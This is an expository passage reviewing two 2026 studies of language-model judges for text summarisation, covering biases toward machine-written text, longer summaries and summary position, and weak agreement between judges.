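Replacing ROUGE with a language-model judge removes the dependence on a reference but brings in other biases. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (February 2026), Fang, Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge's choice depends on how much a summary overlaps with the human one. To keep length from affecting the result, they used only the 562 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and WikiSum, a set of how-to guides, whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words.

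Five language models then summarised each article in about 100 words. Nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, acted as judges. Each judge was given the article, the human summary and a generated summary, and chose the better summary. It did this twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, and Fang and colleagues counted a preference only if it chose the same summary both times. They measured overlap with the human summary by averaging ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and two versions of BLEU, a similar measure based on precision. Few generated summaries overlapped much with the human ones, so they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping their longer phrases. In all, they collected 6,744 summaries and more than 94,000 judgements.

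The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest chose the generated summary more often as its overlap with the human one fell. Mistral, a judge with about 7 billion parameters, consistently preferred the generated summary less than a quarter of the time once the average overlap was above 0.5. When the two summaries were that similar, most judges chose by position. Larger models tended to choose the last summary and smaller ones the first. The judges preferred generated text even when a model with only 1 billion parameters had written it.

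Fang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards machine-written text, but they had no human raters, so the judges may sometimes have been right. The CNN/Daily Mail references are bullet points, and a human reader might also prefer a connected paragraph. The experiment does show that ROUGE and small language-model judges often disagree, because the judges most liked the summaries that overlapped least with the references.

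Zarei and colleagues, in November 2026, studied length and order. They collected 200 science articles published in *The Guardian* between July and October 2025, late enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Four open language models summarised every article. Four judge models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared the summaries two at a time, in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge.

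Length had the largest effect. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the decided pairs, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise each summary to within 10 per cent of a target length, which was a tenth of the article's length. This cut the average difference to about one word, and the longer summary then won 57 per cent of the time. The language-model judges favoured longer summaries, as Sun and colleagues found crowd workers did.

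With length controlled, when the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

Letting the judges call a tie made their verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. But verdicts were most consistent when a judge assessed each quality separately, wrote an analysis before deciding, and could call a tie. Together, the written analysis and the tie option cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. The remaining disagreement was highest for informativeness, at 42.7 per cent, and lowest for fluency, at 4.0 per cent. The judges were therefore least reliable on the choice of content, which is what ROUGE is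 mainly supposed to measure.

Different judges also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree, was between 0.29 and 0.52 for every pair, although all four judges ranked the summarising models in a broadly similar order. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings either, so their results show how consistent the judges are, not how often they are right. Neither they nor Fang and colleagues gave the judges a copied opening to compare or tested the strongest models of 2026.
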